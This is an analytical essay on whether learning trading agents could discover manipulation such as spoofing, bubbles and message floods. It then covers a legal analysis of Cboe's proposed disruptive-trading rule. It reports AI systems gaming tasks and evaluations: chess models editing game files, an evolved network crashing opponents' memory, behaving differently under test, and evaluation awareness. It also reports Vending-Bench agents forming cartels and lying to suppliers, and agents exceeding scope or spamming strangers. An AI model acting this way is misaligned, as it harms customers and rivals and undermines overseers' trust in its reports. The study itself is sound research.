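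The agents got round both problems by learning to respond to price. Goldstein says that in the group's related work on collusion, agents hold back because they have learned that a price beyond some threshold sets off aggressive trading by the others. He says the bubble strategy is similar but more complicated. It also needed more capable agents. Speculators that only reacted to past results didn't produce the pattern, but those with a planning module, which estimates how today's trade will change tomorrow's market, did when the feedback trading was strong.

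The idea that clever traders can profit by encouraging trend followers is much older. *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (2026) traces it to De Long, Shleifer, Summers and Waldmann, who showed that rational speculators may amplify positive-feedback trading. The 2026 paper proves a version for learning agents that trade on an automated market maker, a program that sets prices by a fixed formula. Economists therefore had reason to expect the bubble strategy to be profitable. The new finding is that several separate programs can learn to carry it out together.

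### From simulated markets to real ones

Goldstein is confident that such results are credible evidence about real markets. He argues that people may behave differently in a laboratory, but AI agents "do not know the difference". This answers the worry that the agents would behave differently in a simulation, but the market around them is still artificial, and their profits depend on how it responds.

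Byrd's order-book readers are the clearest example of traders that don't adapt to their losses. Most of them lost about $757,000 every day and kept forecasting in the same way. A real firm would change its program or stop trading. The speculators in the bubble experiments adapt to one another, but they profit from investors whose basic habit is to follow the price.

Real traders don't always adapt quickly, though. Michael Coscia's spoofing programs earned about $28,000 per trading day for ten weeks. Byrd's agent made up to four times as much, but the comparison suggests that it is reasonable to assume rivals will fail to adapt for a few weeks, but not that they will never adapt.

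A second difference is the number of actions an agent can choose from. An agent that picks at random among six actions will perform a particular sequence of four once in 1,296 attempts on average. If it picks among 100 combinations of price, size and direction, the chance falls to one in 100 million. The actual odds of finding spoofing are better than these, because learning improves on random choice and many different sequences would count as spoofing. Still, manipulation is much easier to find by trial and error when there are few actions, although a larger set probably allows more kinds of it.

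Noise also makes the profit slow to detect. At intermediate volatility, the learner in the price-impact model earned 0.0005 per round trip on average, with a standard deviation of 0.0077. It would take about 950 round trips for the average to be two standard errors above zero, and about 6,200 at high volatility. If each round trip lasts 0.39 trading days, that is roughly a year and a half at intermediate volatility and almost ten years at high volatility. A firm that trades hundreds of stocks could collect the same experience in weeks, provided the stocks behave alike.

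In the collusion experiments that Goldstein describes, learning agents earned more than competitive profits when market noise was low or high, but not in between. When noise was high, a few bad experiences made the agents permanently avoid aggressive trading. They all then traded cautiously and earned higher profits, an outcome Goldstein calls "artificial stupidity".

Exploration costs money in a real market but not in a simulator. An agent that tries large bids at random will sometimes have to buy the shares, and a regulator may notice the bids that go unfilled. Few firms would let an untrained agent experiment this way with real money, so most of the learning will presumably happen before the agent starts trading.

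Whether an agent learns to manipulate depends heavily on its training environment. Many simulators replay recorded data. In JaxMARL-HFT, the trading simulator used in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making on Prediction-Market Order Books* (2026), the agents' orders join a fixed stream of historical messages. The traders behind those messages can't react to a false order, so an agent can't learn to fool them, though it might learn to fool other agents in the simulation. A more realistic simulator, in which other traders respond, lets an agent learn both honest trading and spoofing more effectively. An agent that keeps learning after it goes live could also discover forms of manipulation that weren't possible in its simulator.

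Together, these differences make Byrd's profits unrealistic, but they don't remove the mechanism he found. Coscia's false orders misled real trading programs in much the same way. A profit-maximising agent would probably learn to spoof if it trained against responsive rivals, could cancel its orders and faced no penalty. The bubble strategy is less certain to emerge because it also needs several capable agents and a market with strong feedback trading.

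### Could an agent discover a message flood?

These experiments are evidence that learning agents can discover how to manipulate prices, or what other traders believe about prices. None of them let an agent send floods of messages or otherwise interfere with its rivals' systems, so they are not direct evidence that learning agents would discover an infrastructure attack.

In most of these markets, a flood of messages couldn't have worked. The agent in the price-impact model makes one trade per step. JaxMARL-HFT shuffles the agents' messages before they reach the matching engine, so that no agent has a speed advantage, and it measures time in messages instead of seconds. Byrd's market comes closest to allowing a flood, since its traders receive information with realistic delays. But his agent had no action for sending a large batch of messages, and it paid for every request.

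Flooding may also be harder to discover than spoofing. A somewhat larger false order usually gets a somewhat larger response, as Byrd's tests with different sizes showed, so an agent can improve its spoofing step by step. With flooding, if a machine has room for another 200 messages per millisecond, an agent that adds 50 pays for them, sees no benefit, and learns to send fewer. Only an agent that tries adding more than 200 finds out that its rivals slow down.

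Real traffic is less even than this. When a machine is near its limit, a few extra messages can cause a short delay, and an agent that sends them at such moments might learn that it wins more races. Gao and Mizrach's estimate that a few hundred messages could delay a stock's public price also suggests that the threshold may not be very high. But most such delays would earn nothing, so the agent would have to detect a small, irregular gain amid a lot of noise.

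Researchers could test this by taking a market like Byrd's, making each rival spend a little time on every message it receives, and letting the agent choose how many orders to send. In a second version, rivals would process messages instantly. If the agent learned to send floods of orders only in the first version, the delay would probably be why. An agent built on a language model might not need to find the threshold by trial and error, since it could start from what people have written about quote stuffing.

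## AI agents that disabled or cheated opponents outside financial markets

A program once learned to win a board game by overloading its opponents' computers. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of first-hand anecdotes from researchers, describes a 1997 contest in Risto Miikkulainen's graduate class on artificial intelligence at the University of Texas at Austin. The students' programs played five-in-a-row, a form of tic-tac-toe, on an unlimited board. Most of the programs searched through possible moves, but one was a neural network produced by simulated evolution. It won many games by making its first move an enormous distance away. The opposing programs enlarged their stored boards to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, which counted as a forfeit.

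This is a close precedent for a learning agent that discovers an infrastructure attack, because the network won by making its rival's program fail. Cases with modern language models are harder to interpret, because an agent may be able to harm an opponent but never do it, or may do it for reasons that have little to do with competition.

### How selection found the memory crash

Simulated evolution works like the genetic algorithm in Mizuta's artificial market. It makes the most copies of the networks that win most, with small random changes. Suppose one network in 100 opens with a distant move and wins 80% of its games, while the others win 50%. If networks are copied in proportion to their wins, distant openers grow from 1% of the population to about 53% in ten generations.

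The calculation uses only the number of wins, so a win from a crash counts the same as a win from good play. The network didn't have to distinguish between them either. Its input was the board position, which contains no information about an opponent's memory.

The five-in-a-row network could find its attack much more easily than a trading agent could find a message flood, because its output units used an exponential function, which let it select squares over a wide range. In simplified form, the distance of a move is e^x, where x is a signal inside the network. The table assumes that an opponent stores one byte for every square of a board that wide.

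| Signal x | Distance of the move | Memory the opponent needs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 squares | 55 bytes |
| 9 | 8,100 squares | 66 megabytes |
| 12 | 163,000 squares | 26 gigabytes |

Desktop computers in 1997 typically had a few tens of megabytes of memory, so a modest random change in the network could turn an ordinary move into one that crashed the opponent's program. Such a move was no harder to make than any other. The students had not chosen the encoding to harm opponents, but it made the harmful move possible.

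The programs the network played against as it evolved must have had the same weakness, or distant moves would not have raised its score.

The competitive reward clearly caused the attack, since selection depended only on winning. The network was not aware that it was attacking anyone, so it makes little sense to ask whether it chose to.

### Tampering with a chess game

In 2025 Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, had language models play chess against Stockfish, a far stronger program. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises the study, by Bondarenko, Volk, Volkov and Ladish. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, edited the stored position or other files instead of losing in a substantial fraction of the games. These models included OpenAI's o1-preview and o3 and DeepSeek's R1. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which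 are not reasoning models, tried such workarounds only after the researchers hinted that normal play would not succeed.

The setting may have invited the tampering. The researchers asked the models to win when they could hardly do so honestly, and left the files where the models could change them. A model might reasonably have taken the task for a computer puzzle, in which editing a file is a clever solution that cheats nobody. *Explanatory Engagement* distinguishes its own experiment, in which a model sees a tool fail but has no need to hide or falsify anything, from Palisade's, in which honesty conflicts with success.

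I think the objection is partly right, and it is a good reason not to treat the frequency of tampering as a forecast for everyday work. But GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet faced the same hopeless game and left the files alone until they got a hint, so the opportunity can't be the whole explanation. The effect of the hint does support the objection, because it shows that a few words from the researchers could change what a model did. The case for calling it cheating would be much stronger if a model tampered after being clearly told to win only with legal moves.

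Unlike the memory crash, the tampering left Stockfish able to calculate as well as before, but forced it to play on from a position its opponent had rewritten. The equivalent in a market would be a trader changing the exchange's own order book. Trading firms don't have that kind of access, so the chess result is most relevant to agents with broad permissions on a shared computer.

Rivalry is probably not why chess models cheat against Stockfish. Lehman and colleagues describe a program-repair system that scored candidate programs by comparing their output with files containing the right answers. One candidate deleted the files, and the scoring code then gave every candidate a perfect score. The candidate had no opponent to beat, and the deletion helped its competitors as much as itself. A chess model may likewise treat Stockfish as just another obstacle to the result it has to deliver.

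### Competing vending machines

Language-model agents compete directly in Vending-Bench Arena, a test by the San Francisco company Andon Labs. It grew out of the company's *Vending-Bench 2*, in which one model starts with $500, runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year, and is scored on the money it has at the end. In the Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email each other, trade and transfer money. According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, the agents in the July 2026 round knew that their competitors were AIs, but human pseudonyms hid which model ran each machine. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that they were told to make more money than the other models.

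Price-fixing was common for much of the year. Futurism reported in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had formed a cartel. In June, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that only Claude Fable 5 started price collusion in games against Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Fable 5 also formed cartels in nine of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations. Claude Opus 5 later proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

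A cartel mostly hurts customers, who pay more. The agents' rivals can profit from it, but they suffer when somebody cheats. Reece (2026), recapping a TechCrunch article, describes how GPT-5.6 Sol suggested that nobody sell drinks for less than $2.15, when all the agents were paying $1.50 a bottle. When the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14.

Suppose three agents' machines sell 90 bottles a day between them, and customers always pick the cheapest. If every agent charges $2.15, each sells 30 bottles and makes a profit of $19.50. If one agent, Sol, charges $2.14, it sells all 90 and makes $57.60, while the others make nothing until they notice. Sol's undercutting resembles spoofing because the other agents set their prices based on a false signal about what another agent would do. But their machines still worked, and they could win customers back as soon as they cut their prices.

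Two other tactics come closer to damaging a rival's ability to compete. AI in Arabia reports that Claude deliberately steered competitors towards expensive suppliers, a simple case of raising rivals' costs. Fable 5 planned to turn a competitor into a wholesale customer, and wrote of "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain." The agent could then raise the rival's costs at will or stop deliveries, but it would still be using its power as a supplier, without interfering with the rival's computer.

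The rules of the game probably explain much of this. Agents can only email, trade and make payments, so they have many opportunities to lie but few to break anything. An agent could perhaps overload a competitor with pointless emails, since a language model has to read its messages much as a feed handler does, but it couldn't shut down the competitor's machine. An Arena agent leaving its rivals' systems alone is very weak evidence that it would still leave them alone if it had more powerful tools.

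### Were the agents trying to beat each other?

An agent told to finish ahead has a reason to hurt its rivals that an agent told only to make money doesn't have. If an agent with one rival spent $100 to make that rival lose $300, it would improve its lead by $200, but it would also have $100 less, so the spending would be a waste if its only goal were to make money.

Opus 5's cartels look more like an attempt to make money, because a cartel that brings two competitors an extra $1,000 each leaves the gap between them unchanged. This is less clear with three agents, since two of them can gain on the third, and TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 also broke agreements with its rivals. Sol's betrayal fits either motive because it raised Sol's profit and lowered everyone else's.

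Some of the dishonesty occurred without any rivals. While running a business alone, Claude Opus 5.5 paid its supplier $1.35 per soda but told a second supplier that it was paying $1.00, a price the first supplier had refused to give. The second supplier matched the invented price. Andon Labs counts a false figure as a lie only if the model had the true one in front of it when it wrote the false one, or if its reasoning shows that it made the number up.

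*AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* says that misconduct is more pronounced in the Arena than in solo runs. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of competition, because an agent on its own has nobody to form a cartel with and fewer parties to deceive. A better experiment would keep the Arena and change only the instruction, telling agents to earn as much as possible instead of more than the others.

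### The newest models in the Arena

In September 2026 Andon Labs tested three newer models and found that none colluded. The table compares them with two from the July round. The Arena balances come from games against different opponents, so they are comparable only within a round.

| Model | Balance alone | Balance in the Arena | Conduct towards rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | $9,619 | about $7,400 | Proposed a minimum price, then undercut it |
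| Claude Opus 5 (July) | $11,182 | about $7,000 | Proposed or joined cartels in all six games |
| GPT-6 Sol (September) | $14,428 | $10,530 | No collusion |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (September) | $9,235 | $8,094 | Considered and rejected collusion about 30 times |
| Grok 4.7 (September) | $10,537 | $7,930 | No collusion, but lied to rivals |

Opus 5.5 is the clearest example of a model that could have cheated its rivals but decided against it. It had the same means as Opus 5 and repeatedly considered using them. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games without a cartel, so collusion evidently wasn't necessary to win, although four games between the same three models are a small sample.

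Although the cartels stopped, all three agents deceived suppliers. GPT-6 Sol, the first GPT model that Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers, also kept goods it had not been charged for. Opus 5.5 refused refunds to customers, and Grok 4.7 made it a written policy to hide duplicate shipments. Whatever training stopped the cartels seems to have been fairly specific to cartels.

The newest models may also recognise a test, which is another reason to be careful with their good results. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, describes a solo run by Claude Fable 5.2. The model recalled details of the benchmark's design from the research paper, including that every product had a price elasticity (a measure of how sales respond to price). It suspected that suppliers were fake and that customer complaints were part of the exam. It placed only small orders,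 haggled weakly and came twelfth.

In this case suspicion made the agent timid, but it could just as easily make one ruthless, since cheating a simulated competitor hurts nobody. Anthropic has tried to measure how often its models treat a situation as a test and let that affect a substantive choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that this happened in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 and 32% for Opus 5. He complains that the company gives little indication of how, or how much, the awareness changed the models' behaviour.

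Much simpler programs have passed tests by behaving differently during them. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment by Charles Ofria on digital organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves. Ofria moved each new mutant to a separate test environment and deleted any that copied itself faster than its parent. The population evolved to stop copying when it received the test environment's inputs, but it still copied at full speed outside. The organisms had no concept of an examiner, so an agent can behave differently in a test than in real life even if it isn't trying to deceive anyone.

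### Agents with real computers and real money

Agents have more ways to do damage in experiments outside a simulator. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven models each received $300, an unlocked computer and instructions to make as much money as possible in 72 hours. Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that its providers blocked it. It then sent strangers invoices for more than $12,000 for work it had never done. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' addresses from an online forum and spammed them. Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices, and the seven businesses earned nothing.

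The unwanted messages went to strangers, and the instruction didn't mention any competitor. A flood of such messages can therefore come from an agent that is only trying to make sales, without regard for whom it bothers. On an exchange, an agent acting this way could slow rivals down without intending to. These agents also did less than they were free to do, since almost all of them spent most of the time in sleep loops.

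Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* adds a contest to this kind of setup, with agents competing to make the most profit from real businesses that they invent and run. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes the first results, from December. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece, bank accounts, web hosting and a browser. All 15 businesses lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra made no sales but came first because it lost the least, an average of $89 per business.

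A ranking like this could reward sabotage, because an agent moves up if another agent's business does worse. But the businesses had little reason to compete for customers. One sold last-minute funeral programmes and another a Santa-themed service, so disabling either would hardly have sent buyers to the other. Two firms trying to trade on the same out-of-date price have a far stronger incentive to sabotage each other.

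### Breaking into a hardened network

How a current model behaves in a vending-machine contest doesn't show whether it could disable a competitor's computers. Some of the best evidence on that question comes from the AI Security Institute, a UK government research body. Its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network whose design had gone through a security review. The network's builders planted no route for an attacker to find.

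The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models compromised the network in every completed run, without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

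The model succeeded in all 12 attempts, which would have had less than a 5% chance of happening if its true success rate on this network were below 78%. Progress has been fast. The institute had reported only in April that a model had, for the first time, completed an attack on a small, weakly defended network.

The conditions favoured the attacker. The institute had switched off the cyber safeguards that the public versions of the models have. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Even the fastest run took five hours and 18 minutes, so a real company might have noticed an intruder well before it finished. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre still took the results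 seriously and advised organisations to reassess their resilience now.

Results on real products are less one-sided. The security company Irregular tests models on actual software and hardware, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives the share of challenges each model solved.

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

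GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy used about $50 of computing. C, the cost of an attack, is therefore almost irrelevant next to a prize like the roughly £142,000 a day in the London latency races. The other terms in the profit condition matter more. Breaking into a competitor's network is a serious crime, so F is large, and a trading firm that suddenly starts losing races has good reason to investigate. An intruder in a firm's office network would also have to reach the trading machines and slow them by a few microseconds without causing an obvious failure.

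The institute told the models to break in, so these tests measure only their ability to do so. The tests don't show whether the models would choose to break in while pursuing another goal, or whether competition would push them towards it.

Evidence on that choice is mixed. OpenAI says in its safety overview that GPT-6 Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that the model tried to attack people who maintain freely available software, and that it exceeded its scope in independent tests. Both accounts can be accurate, because a model can cross boundaries less often than its predecessor and still cross some. Other agents left their test environments in 2026 and broke into the systems of outside organisations, but these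 appear to have been bystanders, not rivals.

Software maintainers are still a worrying target, because a supply chain attack corrupts a component that many organisations use and can therefore reach a company the attacker never touches directly. Trading firms use shared components too. A firm that gave such an agent a profit target, a browser and permission to run code would have to rely on the agent not to attack others, whereas Byrd's trading agent could choose from only six actions.

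## Cboe's proposed rule on disruptive trading and the problem of intent

In January 2026 Cboe, the Chicago options exchange, proposed a single rule against false orders, message floods and broken packets. Most of its eleven prohibitions depend on what the sender intended or on a danger the sender ignored. These tests work for a trader like Michael Coscia, who told his programmer what he wanted, but they work poorly for a learning agent, which may learn to flood an exchange with messages without anyone at the firm having thought of it.

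### What the rule would have prohibited

Proposed Rule 8.23, as the SEC published it, begins by requiring member firms to send every order either to make a genuine trade or "in good faith for legitimate purposes". The eleven items are examples of purposes and practices that break this general duty, and Cboe reserved the right to punish others.

Items 1 to 4 cover deception and secret arrangements: spoofing, messages meant to mislead, trades that the parties have agreed to reverse, and orders that tip someone off about another incoming order. Item 5 restricts immediate-or-cancel (IOC) orders, which trade at once with whatever is available, with any remainder cancelled. Firms could use them only to trade with orders in the book, and not excessively. Thousands of unfilled IOC orders put much the same load on an exchange as thousands of ordinary orders sent and withdrawn.

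The other six items deal with systems and messages.

| Item | Conduct | State of mind required |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Sending messages to overload or delay the systems of the exchange or of other participants | Intent |
| 7 | Sending messages that could disrupt those systems | Intent or recklessness |
| 8 | Sending messages that disrupt orderly trading or fair execution | Intent or recklessness |
| 9 | Repeatedly sending messages that can't lead to a trade, in order to reduce latency | Purpose of reducing latency |
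| 10 | Submitting deliberately incomplete, corrupted or malformed data | Knowing that the data are broken |
| 11 | Repeatedly preventing any message from reaching a gateway and being processed | None stated |

Item 6 nearly defines an infrastructure attack. It protects other participants' systems as well as the exchange's, so it would cover a flood of messages that the exchange can easily handle but a rival's feed handler cannot. It also mentions splitting one order into several messages, which could let a firm send the start of an order early and decide on the rest later, much like speculative triggering.

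Item 7 is much wider. It covers recklessly sending a message with "the potential to disrupt", even if the sender wished no harm and caused none. It might have covered the 2013 software fault that made Citadel resend filled orders, if the firm had ignored an obvious weakness in its controls. Another part of the rule generally excuses accidental orders, so a careful firm with the same fault would probably not have broken the rule.

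Item 9 prohibits some conduct that hardly affects rivals. Many connected computers send "heartbeats", short messages showing that a connection still works. A trading firm can also send messages merely to keep its own equipment ready, which traders call "warming the pipes". A computer often responds faster if the code and data it needs are still in its fastest memory. This practice speeds up the sender and adds only a small load to shared equipment, so everyone else stays about as fast as before.

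Item 11 is the least clear. "Any message" could mean a rival's order that someone blocks, or an order that the sender deliberately spoils so that the gateway never processes it. On the second reading, Cboe would punish something that Eurex supports, since Eurex gives firms special addresses where its switches delete unwanted orders.

An important question in the Eurex dispute was whether broken packets count as messages. Cboe's *Disruptive Practices* (2026), a circular to its members, defines a message as any Ethernet frame, packet or similar unit sent to the exchange's gateway application. A fragment that breaks off before its destination address is arguably not sent to the gateway. Item 10 refers to "data" rather than messages, so it would probably cover such a fragment anyway.

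The rule also lists conduct that is normally acceptable. For example, a firm may place orders at many prices to get an early place in each queue, then cancel them when the market changes. This can look like spoofing from outside, because large orders appear and vanish at several prices. To tell the two apart, Cboe would consider factors such as the size and duration of the orders, the firm's past trading, the effect on others and general market conditions.

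### The objections

Cboe filed the rule on 20 January under a fast procedure meant for uncontroversial changes, and announced in a circular that it would start to operate on 19 February. The exchange argued that it was only writing down what its members already had to do under a broad duty to follow "just and equitable principles of trade". But the law firm Katten points out in a critical analysis of the filing that much of the earlier guidance had never gone through public comment either. Katten quotes a letter from the Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association (SIFMA), a trade group, which counted more than 30 separate items in the rule. The Principal Traders Group (PTG), another trade group, complained of "patently vague language".

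The SEC suspended the rule on 20 March, a month after its planned start, in an order titled *Suspension of and Order Instituting Proceedings* (2026). It then invited comments on whether to approve the rule. Katten's *Cboe Defends Proposed Disruptive Trading Rule in Response to Industry Pushback* describes the arguments that followed.

SIFMA and PTG objected to the word "excessive" in the item on IOC orders because the rule set no number. Cboe replied that it would consider the circumstances of each case, to avoid punishing honest orders in a volatile market. This is a reasonable way to judge a person after the event, but it gives a programmer little guidance. A firm can train an agent never to send more than 1,000 IOC orders a second, but it can't easily train one to avoid "excessive" use if the limit changes with the market and only the exchange knows what it is.

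Cboe did clarify that members may aim an IOC order at an order that is still on its way to the book. In April 2025 it had told them not to send IOC orders in anticipation of an order that might arrive. That guidance could have made ordinary fast trading an offence, because a firm that reacts quickly to news often has to guess which orders will be on the book when its own arrives.

The trade groups also said that item 7 would force firms to assess how their messages affect other participants' systems, a requirement they called "neither workable nor clearly defined". It would be unfair to expect a firm to predict a particular rival's delay. If a firm sends 400 extra messages in a millisecond, the burst is harmless to a rival whose computer has room for 500 more, but it delays a rival with room for only 200, and the sender knows neither figure. The objection is much weaker if the burst is a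 hundred times the firm's normal rate and has no trading purpose, because the firm can then see the danger without knowing anything about its rivals.

Cboe admitted that items 6, 7 and 8 overlap and said it planned to refine and perhaps combine them in an amendment. Katten could not tell whether the recklessness standard would survive. The exchange was also willing to consider an express intent requirement for items 9 and 11, though it thought phrases such as "pattern and practice" already implied one. That seems doubtful for item 11, because a faulty program can block messages the same way every day without anyone intending it.

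However, Cboe kept its ban on messages sent to reduce latency rather than to trade. It also refused to let firms test their systems with live orders in real products, because it already provides products for testing.

### Three words about recklessness

The hardest argument was over how Cboe could prove intent. Its proposal closely follows the rules of American futures exchanges, especially Rule 575 of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). According to Katten, the futures rules require intent for spoofing, misleading messages and attempts to overload or delay the exchange's systems, but recklessness is enough for messages that might disrupt systems or orderly trading. Cboe's proposal makes the same distinction.

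The futures exchanges can infer intent without a confession if the trader's conduct was "more likely than not" intended to cause a prohibited disruption. Cboe copied that wording and added that it could also find intent if the conduct "was reckless". This addition could undo the distinction in the list, because an exchange could charge a firm with spoofing, which requires intent, and then prove only recklessness.

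Cboe defended the addition by saying that "more likely than not intended" is a lower standard than recklessness. Katten rightly finds this hard to understand, because "more likely than not" describes how strong the evidence must be, while intent and recklessness describe what it must show. On that standard, an exchange proves intent if it is 51% sure that a trader meant to delay others, and recklessness if it is 51% sure that he ignored an obvious danger of delaying them. Both require the same strength of evidence, but recklessness is the less serious accusation.

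If recklessness can stand in for an intention to cancel, the exchange could accuse an honest market maker that cancels most of its orders of being reckless about whether it would cancel. In Coscia's case, the court reasoned that the federal anti-spoofing law does not cover such firms because it requires proof of intent. Cboe's wording would have weakened that protection on its own exchange. Cboe said it would consider changing the wording to match its normal standard for starting a disciplinary case, but continued to defend using recklessness.

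Even without the three words, the proposal would have made spoofing easier to punish in the options market. Regulators have usually treated spoofing in securities as fraud, which, according to Katten, requires an intentional misrepresentation of a material fact. Under Rule 575 and Cboe's version, an exchange doesn't have to show that the false impression was material.

### How the proposal ended

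The SEC originally had until 1 August to decide, but on 30 July it extended the deadline to 30 September to consider the comments (*Notice of Designation of a Longer Period for Commission Action*, 2026).

The proposed rule seems to have been either rejected by the SEC or withdrawn by Cboe. On 25 November, it was in neither Cboe's list of pending rule filings nor its list of approved or effective ones. Delay alone wouldn't explain the absence, because under the Securities Exchange Act a proposal counts as approved if the SEC misses its final deadline. Withdrawal seems more likely than rejection, because Cboe had already said that it might rewrite several provisions, and more than 20 other filing numbers from 2026 are also missing from the lists. Cboe had not listed a replacement by that date.

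This doesn't make message floods lawful on Cboe. The exchange says nearly everything in the proposal already breaks its existing rules, and Katten warned members that the exchange could still discipline them under the "just and equitable principles" rule. Members still face the same prohibitions in a vaguer form, so the trade groups may have prevailed on procedure but ended up with less of the clarity they were asking for.

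### The European rule on effects

The EU's Market Abuse Regulation takes a different approach. Article 12(2)(c) lists ways of placing, changing or cancelling orders that count as market manipulation, and it names algorithmic and high-frequency trading.

It must show that the orders did one of the following, or were likely to:

- disrupted or delayed the trading system of the venue;
- made it harder for others to identify genuine orders, for example by overloading the order book;
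- created a false or misleading signal about supply, demand or price.

Under the article's general definition of manipulation, the orders must also have given a false or misleading signal, been likely to give one, or held the price at an artificial level. Deception that affects the price also counts. Under part of the definition, the trader has a defence if it had legitimate reasons and followed an accepted market practice.

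The text of this provision doesn't require the regulator to prove intent to manipulate. Criminal law is stricter about intent, and a separate EU directive requires member states to criminalize manipulation at least when it is serious and intentional.

The European rule is therefore better suited to a learning agent, but it doesn't cover every infrastructure attack. Suppose a trader sends thousands of valid buy orders and cancels them. The burst delays the exchange and also creates a false impression of demand, so it could meet both conditions. If the trader instead sends malformed packets that never enter the order book, they give no impression of supply or demand. The regulator would have to argue that the delay itself misled people, perhaps because it left old prices on their screens. The provision on delays also refers to the venue's trading system, whereas Cboe's item 6 expressly protects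 the systems of other participants.

### A flood that nobody ordered

Suppose a firm trains an agent to maximise its daily profit from trading options, and lets it choose how many orders to send. During training, the agent wins more races when it sends and cancels 2,000 orders immediately after stock-index futures move, because its rivals' computers fall behind, so it learns to do this. The firm checks the agent's profits but not its messages, then deploys it on a real exchange.

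On the first day, it would be difficult to prove that the firm intended to delay anyone. Its staff intended to make money, and the delay was a means they didn't know about. The exchange might look for an intention in the agent instead. One test would be to retrain it in a simulated market that is the same in every way except that bursts no longer slow anybody down. If the new version never learns to send bursts, the delay was probably what made them worth sending. (Simply running the old version in the new market would be less informative, because a program that has stopped learning may continue to send bursts that no longer earn anything.)

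This test would show what the bursts achieved for the agent, but not that a person had a prohibited intention. Investigators normally look for a company's intention in what its people knew and wanted. The firm could also cite Cboe's exception for "unintentional or accidental" orders, but that defence would be weak because nothing malfunctioned and the agent sent the orders it had learned to send.

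Cboe's proposal states that ignorance is no defence to "intentional or reckless conduct", but the exchange would still have to show that the conduct was intentional or reckless.

Once a risk manager reads the logs, sees that the profits follow the bursts and leaves the agent running, the firm is using a message flood deliberately, and it no longer matters much who invented the tactic. An intent rule is therefore fairly effective against a firm that monitors its agents, but it also gives firms an incentive not to monitor them.

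A recklessness standard addresses part of this problem. The futures exchanges use a court's definition, quoted by Katten, under which conduct is reckless if it "departs so far from the standards of ordinary care" that the person must almost certainly have been aware of it. A firm that set no limit on messages, ignored alerts and never examined what its agent was doing could well be found reckless, but a firm that had run sensible tests and missed the flood of messages probably would not.

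Whether a danger is obvious also depends on what people already know. Byrd showed in 2022 that a profit-seeking agent with six ordinary actions can learn to spoof, so a firm that trains a similar agent can hardly call spoofing a surprise. No published experiment has yet shown a trading agent discovering quote stuffing, which means flooding an exchange with messages. A firm whose agent did this could cite that gap in its defence, although traders have known about the tactic since at least 2010. The defence would be much less convincing after the first public case.

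A rule about effects avoids these questions because it doesn't depend on what the firm knew. The exchange still has to show that the agent's messages caused the delay, rather than the general rush after the news. The exchange can measure a queue at its own gateway but may know very little about delays inside a rival's computers. If any harmful burst is punishable, a firm might be punished for an accident it had taken every reasonable step to prevent.

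### What each standard would make a firm do

These standards also affect how much a firm spends on testing before it lets an agent trade. In this invented example, a flood would cost other traders £10 million.

| | No testing | Basic testing | Thorough testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of testing per year | £0 | £100,000 | £300,000 |
| Chance of a flood in a year | 10% | 4% | 1% |
| Average harm to others per year | £1,000,000 | £400,000 | £100,000 |
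| Testing and harm together | £1,000,000 | £500,000 | £400,000 |

Thorough testing is best for the market as a whole, but the firm will choose it only if it must pay for all the harm it causes, whatever it knew. If it pays only for intentional floods, it saves money by not testing, because it can't have intended a flood it didn't know about. If it pays for recklessness, and basic testing is enough to show that it wasn't reckless, it will do only basic testing.

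That last result assumes that the exchange always catches the flood. If it catches only one in three, the firm pays, on average, only a third of the harm from each flood. Basic testing then costs the firm about £233,000 a year, including payments, while thorough testing costs about £333,000. The firm will choose basic testing unless the penalty for a flood is more than £20 million, twice the harm. So liability for effects gives the right incentive only if detection is good or penalties are well above the harm. The example also leaves out any profit from the flood, which would further weaken the firm's incentive to test.

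### Who should answer for the agent

In *Ethical Issues for Autonomous Trading Agents* (2017), Michael Wellman, a computer scientist, and Uday Rajan, a finance professor, both at the University of Michigan, argued that more competent trading agents will initiate a wider range of actions on their own, so the ethical and legal boundaries need to be clearer. An agent searching for profit may arrive at a strategy that a person would have had to plan, and a prohibition that depends on the planner's intent is then hard to apply.

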